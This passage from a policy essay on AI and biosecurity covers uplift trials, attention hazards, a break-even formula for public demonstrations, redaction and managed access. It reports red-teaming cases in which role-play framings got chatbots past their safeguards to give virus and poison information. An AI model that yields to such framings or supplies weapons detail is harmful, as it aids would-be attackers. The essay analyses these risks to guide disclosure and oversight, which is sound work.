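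A reanalysis published in November 2026 suggests that bad advice from the models was another reason. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, worked through the AI group's transcripts and notebooks with colleagues from SecureBio and RAND. In one core task, the original analysis had counted 56 people as choosing the right materials. Only 12 of them (21%) succeeded, which suggested that most had failed for lack of manual skill. But the notebooks showed that only 29 had used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt, and 41% of those 29 succeeded.

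This weakens the argument, made by Ouagrham-Gormley and others, that the need for hands-on knowledge stops novices. Some novices failed because they chose wrongly, and a better model could choose for them. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that these people might have failed at the bench anyway, so the 41% figure may overstate the novices' manual skill. SecureBio, some of whose staff helped to run the hackathon, has also warned about this danger since then. Another of its articles, *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026), argues that the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills. But the recount is based on notebooks that participants kept at the time, and a sceptic would have to explain what they wrote.

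### What an official should conclude

By mid-2025, AI models made novices much better at answering hard biology questions but at most modestly better at laboratory work. An official who had seen only the test tubes at the White House should have become somewhat less worried about amateurs after reading the laboratory trial. Several experts did lower their estimates of the risk, according to a post by one of the trial's co-authors for METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models.

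But mid-2025 models are a poor guide to those of December 2026. Companies released four new leading models while the laboratory trial was still running, and many more have followed. Higher test scores since then do not by themselves show that uplift has grown, because models were already beating experts on such tests in 2025, when the novices in the laboratory mostly failed. The reanalysis is more useful evidence. It identified mistakes that had held people back and found that 2026 models no longer make several of them, which is a reason to expect more uplift if someone repeats the trial.

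Newer trials suggest the same, though none of the AI company trials below involved laboratory work. Anthropic reported in 2026 that its Claude Mythos 5 model gave non-experts significant uplift in chemical weapons planning compared with a control group that had only the internet. In a biological exercise, five teams of non-experts reported moderate to high uplift at most steps, but every plan still had critical gaps. People's own reports of uplift are weak evidence. In the laboratory trial, participants without AI became more convinced over the weeks that it would have helped them, while those with AI became less convinced that it did.

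For Mythos 5.1, tested later that year, Anthropic says it is hard to be certain whether the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons, but applies safeguards as though it could. Its testers noticed that users who knew how to challenge the model usually caught its errors, while others carried them forward. This suggests that someone with a biology degree may gain more than a novice, a possibility that *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* also raises. Most specialists interviewed for Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* were more worried about sophisticated attackers than about novices, so the large trials of novices may have studied the wrong people.

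The choice of control group can also make a new model look safer than it is. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices planned how to reconstruct a virus with either Beam or an existing model, Kimi K3. This comparison can show whether releasing Beam would add to what people can already get from Kimi K3, but not how much either model helps beyond a search engine. Reflection concluded that neither model offers material uplift to novices, but the trial cannot rule uplift out because, by Reflection's own account, the sample was small, one result was a significant outlier and the study was not statistically significant.

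Officials should therefore ask how old the models in a study were, who used them, and what the control group had. They could also pay for newer studies. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, which is little for a government, and the co-author writing for METR proposes running one about every six months. Companies would keep releasing models between trials and could tighten a model's safeguards if a trial turned out badly. The post acknowledges that this does not work for irreversible releases. Open-weight models are the obvious example, so officials would need evidence about those before release, which was the sound part of the hackathon's warning.

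Even a reliable uplift figure does not measure the risk of an attack. The forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* thought that if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. It makes sense that risk would rise less than skill. According to Transformer, American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and medicine a year, and biological attacks remain extremely rare, so a lack of skill cannot be all that prevents them.

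### What the results tell an attacker

Potential attackers can read these studies too. In the laboratory trial, 94% of participants failed to complete the core tasks, despite having a stocked laboratory and eight weeks. This result gives the opposite impression to the warnings that Zawahiri recalled, and someone looking for a promising method might well rule this one out. There is no direct evidence that anyone has, but a null result is probably the least dangerous kind to publish.

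It can still do harm, though. An accurate account of how hard anthrax is to use might have led al-Qaeda to choose something that worked. The discouragement also weakens as models improve, and anyone who reads the reanalysis learns that some of the obstacles of 2025 are gone.

The computer-based study is more likely to encourage misuse. It contains no instructions, but it shows that people with little training can outscore experts by using tools anyone can get, which Zhang and colleagues call an attention hazard. They also report that about 90% of the participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty in getting past the models' safeguards. That finding may be the most encouraging one in the paper for an attacker who had assumed a chatbot would refuse.

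Researchers cannot avoid the problem by publishing only null results, because readers would learn to take silence as a sign that a model helped. Reflection has already said it is running laboratory trials of more capable models. If it never publishes the results, some readers will assume the models helped.

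## Deciding what to show, to whom and in how much detail

### What an attacker would learn

A demonstrator should first ask what a bad actor would learn from the demonstration. After its closed session in April 2026, the House Committee on Homeland Security relayed NCITE's finding that extremists are increasingly turning to models without safeguards. Those extremists would learn nothing from a demonstration that such models exist.

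The most detailed case is an alleged plot in India. Indago's *Disrupted ISKP Affiliated Ricin Plot in India* (2025) dates the arrest of a 35-year-old doctor and two other men in Gujarat to 8 and 9 November 2025, although The New York Times puts the doctor's arrest in August. Investigators accuse him of trying to make the poison ricin for Islamic State. According to Alexe's *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface* (2026), he used search engines and at least one chatbot to look for chemicals and suppliers, but had not isolated any ricin when the police intervened. India's National Investigation Agency has since charged all three men (News On AIR, *NIA chargesheets doctor, 2 others in ISIS-linked bio-terror plot*, 2026). If the allegations are true, at least one would-be poisoner thought of asking a chatbot, though it is unclear where he got the idea.

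In July 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons and biological weapons (summarised in Pearl, 2026, *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*). Most of the questions concerned poisons, and experts who later reviewed the exchanges judged some of the answers "deadly accurate". OpenAI banned the users but did not notify the authorities. It says it notifies them when it sees a credible danger. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* reports OpenAI employees as saying that high school biology students could have followed some of ChatGPT's guides. The people who asked are a tiny share of ChatGPT's users, and some were presumably just curious.

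Pearl suspects that reliable books are still more dangerous than chatbots. He mentions members of Boko Haram who reportedly asked a chatbot how to modify motorcycles for jumping, and points out that a good book on motorcycles would probably have helped them too. That is a fair point about uplift, but the example also suggests that some groups are already in the habit of asking chatbots.

The defence that "they already know" is only partly true, because a warning can reach people who had not thought of using AI and can draw attention to one method among the many that others had considered. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, an online essay, suggests that the number of deaths may depend heavily on how salient AI-enabled bioterrorism is to potential terrorists. The author fears that a few heavily reported incidents could inspire imitators, as mass shootings have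 in the United States, and admits in a footnote that the essay may make the idea more salient.

A commenter replied that the security writer Bruce Schneier once ran a contest for cheap and destructive terrorist plots, and that terrorists do not seem to attempt such plots. The author agreed that potential bioterrorists are few, but doubted they are few enough to rule out a handful of slightly competent attempts. The contest is also a poor comparison for most demonstrations. If Bostrom is right that attackers mainly lack a way to choose among methods, a long list of plots helps them little, whereas a demonstration usually presents a single method.

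How much an attacker learns depends on how specific the demonstration is. Newspapers have reported for years that chatbots will discuss weapons, so another general warning adds little. But even an extremist who uses chatbots every day might not know which model will answer questions about weapons, what wording gets past its safeguards or which pathogen it recommends.

### A break-even calculation

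A demonstrator who expects some unwanted interest can work out how much would be too much. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

Expected harm is the number of attempts, times the chance that each succeeds, times the harm a success does. Suppose that a demonstration raises the number of attempts by a fraction *a*. With probability *q* it also brings about a safeguard that would not otherwise have existed, and this safeguard cuts each attempt's chance of success by a fraction *r*. On average the chance of success then falls by *qr*, so the demonstration multiplies expected harm by

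(1 + *a*)(1 − *qr*).

The demonstration lowers expected harm only if this is below 1, which means that *a* must be smaller than *qr* / (1 − *qr*).

If the demonstration has a 5% chance of producing the safeguard (*q* = 0.05), and the safeguard would make attempts 40% less likely to succeed (*r* = 0.4), then *qr* is 0.02 and *a* must stay below 0.02 / 0.98, or about 2%. A demonstration that led to three extra attempts for every hundred would do more harm than good.

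The limit is lower if the safeguard takes time. Attackers can act on a news story at once, while officials have to draft the safeguard, consult on it and fund it. If it arrives two years into a five-year period, it works for only three of those years, which reduces *qr* to 0.012 and the limit to about 1.2%. Two years is not a pessimistic assumption, given how late the White House already was with the DNA screening framework that the Office of Senator Ossoff asked about.

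Attention may also fade, which strengthens the case for the demonstration. If all the extra attempts come in the first of the five years, attempts that year could rise by up to 6% before the demonstration did net harm.

The alternative to going public is often a private briefing rather than silence. Suppose a briefing attracts no attackers and has the same 5% chance of producing the safeguard immediately, while publicity would double that chance to 10%. The briefing multiplies expected harm by 0.98 and publicity multiplies it by 0.96(1 + *a*), so publicity is better only if it raises attempts by less than about 2.1%. If publicity raised the chance only to 6%, the limit would be about 0.4%. The choice therefore depends on how much publicity adds to what a briefing would have achieved, which demonstrators will overestimate if they attribute every later reform to their publicity.

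Nobody has measured *a*, and doing so would be very hard. The New York Times counts a few dozen biological attacks worldwide since 1970, which is less than one a year. Even if there were ten attempts for every attack, a 2% rise would mean about one extra attempt every six years, which is too small an increase to detect statistically.

The formula also treats all attempts as equally dangerous. People who get the idea from the news may be less competent than those who were already planning something, and then the limit on *a* is too strict. But Zawahiri's memo is mainly evidence that a warning can steer a group towards a method. If the new method is more dangerous than the old one, expected harm rises even if the number of attempts doesn't.

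A demonstrator can't do much to measure *a* but can raise *q* a lot by choosing an audience that can fix the problem. If a company had a 50% chance of promptly adding the same safeguard after seeing the demonstration, the limit on *a* would be 25% instead of 2%. For a flaw in one company's model, that company is usually a better first audience than a legislature.

### Closed rooms and harmless substitutes

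A private briefing avoids the attention effect only if it stays private. Reporters received NCITE's research during the House briefing and got members' accounts of it the same day. A session for the whole House with reporters outside the door is close to a publication, while a quiet meeting with three committee staff is much closer to the zero in the calculation. Organisers who want press coverage should judge the event as though it were public.

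A demonstrator can also replace the dangerous task with a harmless one that needs the same skills. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, participants grew cells that had tested negative for human pathogens, worked with a harmless strain of *E. coli*, and produced a virus that does not cause disease. The tasks were also unconnected, so someone who finished all five had not assembled anything dangerous. This let the researchers publish their success criteria, statistical plan and code for anyone to check. However, such tests are less realistic. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had to combine the steps into one workflow, and a sceptic can fairly doubt that the results carry over to a real weapon.

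Alexe similarly recommends that chatbot testers examine how a model behaves at the edge of what it should refuse, for instance whether it offers a euphemism that would make a forbidden question acceptable, without pressing for a full harmful answer. An official watching such a test can see a safeguard fail without seeing harmful instructions, but the test won't persuade anyone who doubts that the instructions would work.

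### What redaction leaves in

In 2026, scientists gave The New York Times transcripts of more than a dozen conversations with AI, and the transcripts show how hard it is to decide what to leave out. The most alarming account came from David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist whom an AI company had hired to test a model before its release. He said its answers included instructions for making a well-known pathogen resist treatment and for releasing it, with some points he had not thought to ask about. He asked the newspaper to withhold the pathogen's name and other specifics because he feared inspiring an attack. Esvelt held back some of his own chats because he considered them too dangerous to share.

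Relman did not name the chatbot either, but his reason was that he had signed a confidentiality agreement with its maker. He thought the safeguards the company added after his testing were insufficient. Withholding the name may keep a few attackers away from the model, but it also spares the company from having to answer his criticism.

The newspaper did print one of the ways a chatbot had suggested for spreading a pathogen over a city. Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert who reviewed the transcripts, said that chats about logistics could help skilled biologists refine an attack, because their main difficulty is often turning a virus into a weapon. If Kuhn is right, the article withheld names that a skilled attacker could probably do without, but printed an idea about the part of an attack where such a person most needs help. The article gave no instructions, but in Bostrom's typology an idea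 alone can be a hazard.

The article also described some of the roles that Esvelt plays when he questions chatbots. Four months later Alexe, who discusses the article at length, used one of those roles with another chatbot and got information about a virus's structure and biology. She was doing research and may have thought of the role herself, but an attacker could have copied it just as easily. She blacked out the sensitive parts of her screenshots but named the platform, so readers know where to ask for the missing text. Redaction works only if readers cannot get the same answer from the same model, and, as Bostrom warned, a conspicuous black bar may make them more curious.

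Zhang and colleagues published no answers. They acknowledge in a closing statement that their paper documents a "barrier-lowering" attention hazard. They published the finding anyway because, they argue, concealing it would hide a fast-changing risk from the people who have to govern it. They add that they left out all operational detail and reported only aggregated results.

Leaving out instructions reduces the data hazard, but the hazard they name is the attention hazard, which comes from the headline result. They could not leave out that result and still have a paper, so their case for publishing rests on the benefit to defenders. That case is reasonable because officials had little other evidence of this kind, but they do not estimate either the benefit or the hazard in the statement.

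### Fixing the flaw first

Esvelt hopes that publicity will push AI companies to tighten their safeguards. He told The New York Times that they cannot fix a weakness that no expert has pointed out to them. That is a better reason to tell the companies than to tell a newspaper's readers. He has consulted for Anthropic and OpenAI, and he said that Anthropic had adjusted Claude's filters to refuse questions about one threat to crops. The best argument for publicity is that a private warning may not be enough, because an older version of Claude still answered when reporters asked about that threat.

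Security researchers who find a software flaw commonly report it to the maker in confidence and publish only after a fix is available. Microsoft and its partners tried this in biology, in the study of redesigned proteins that Ossoff cited. *The Paraphrase Project* (Wittmann, Alexanian et al., 2025) describes how they worked with four DNA synthesis companies to fix the screening software. The fix greatly improved detection of the variants most likely to work.

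They began in late 2023 and published in *Science* in October 2025. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, the partners worked in confidence for ten months and delayed publication until companies had widely adopted the repair. For this flaw, *q* in the calculation was close to 1, a more favourable value than most demonstrators get.

But the approach suits software better than biology. A software company can send the same repair to every customer, and an attacker must then find one who hasn't installed it. DNA companies do not all use the same screening. Microsoft says that companies have adopted the repair globally, but its *Strengthening biosecurity in the era of AI* (2026) says that no universal rule requires them to screen every order to the same level. The letter from the Office of Senator Ossoff adds that some may not screen customers thoroughly or keep records of past orders.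 An attacker needs only one careless supplier, and an article about the flaw gives him a reason to look for one. Publicity can therefore reduce *r*, the protection the repair provides.

Some biological weaknesses take far longer to fix than software. If a demonstration reveals that people have no immunity to a particular virus, the fix is a vaccine, which must be developed, made and distributed. AI models fall in between. A company can change the safeguards on a model it hosts and withdraw the old version, but it cannot recall an open-weight model from the people who have downloaded it. For open-weight models, "publish after the fix" may mean never publishing, or publishing once some other defence, such as better DNA screening, is in place.

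### Secrecy and credibility

The details that a demonstrator withholds are often the ones a sceptic needs to check the claim. In reply to The New York Times, OpenAI said that one of Esvelt's examples did not "meaningfully increase someone's ability to cause real-world harm". Google said that its own biologists had found only harmless public information in his chats with Gemini, and that its newest models would refuse the "more serious" requests. Alexandra Sanderford of Anthropic said there was an enormous difference between plausible-sounding text and what someone would need to act. Any of them may be right, but a reader can't tell because the article leaves out the passages that would settle it.

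Trusted reviewers can help. The newspaper showed the transcripts to seven experts in virology and biosecurity, and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University found some of the proposed strategies "remarkably creative and realistic". This doesn't contradict Google, since a plan can be realistic and already in print. An expert can judge from a transcript whether an answer is accurate, but measuring how much it adds to what a search engine provides requires a control group. A demonstrator should therefore say which question the reviewers answered.

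Reviewers can also judge whether to publish. For the laboratory trial, an advisory board of ten experts assessed the ethical risks of publishing the results and authorised publication. Two of the funders each had a representative on the board, and one of the two was the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies. Readers might wonder whether the board would have approved a result that embarrassed the industry as readily. Hong and colleagues had registered the trial publicly before it began, which partly addresses this concern because outsiders could have noticed if the results never appeared.

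Few people are qualified to do this work. Kuhn, who reviewed the transcripts for the newspaper, also sat on the trial's advisory board, and Hanke sat on another of its committees. Two reviews by the same few people provide less assurance than two independent ones, though the overlap is no sign of bias.

The *Science* study went further by letting outsiders apply to see what it withheld. Some of the government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts the researchers consulted wanted everything published so that others could reproduce the work, while others urged restraint. Microsoft says the researchers compromised by sorting their data and code into tiers by hazard and giving them to IBBIS, a biosecurity nonprofit. Scientists who want access must give their name, affiliation and purpose. An expert committee reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that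 includes a duty of confidentiality. The arrangement allows material to be released once the risk subsides, and Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to keep it running.

Another advantage of this kind of managed access over secrecy is that the gatekeeper knows who has the material. Carter and Butchello (2026) make this point about AI tools in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, where they say that controlling access also provides a basis for overseeing how people use the tools. Carter was also on the trial's advisory board.

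Managed access is much better for a sceptical scientist than having to trust the demonstrator, because it lets him rerun the analysis. But he needs the committee's approval first, and if he finds a mistake in the sensitive part, his confidentiality agreement may prevent him from showing the public what it was. Everyone else still has to trust someone, though it can now be someone other than the demonstrator. A demonstrator who expects a company to dispute the result could ask it to agree on the reviewers and the questions they will answer before either side knows the reviewers' findings.

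Officials can assess a demonstration better than the public can, because they can ask to see the full material in private and have government scientists check it. But several of the US government's leading biosecurity experts, including the top scientist on the National Security Council, left in 2025, and The New York Times reported the following April that nobody had replaced them. A White House official replied that some staff at the White House and several agencies still worked on biodefence.
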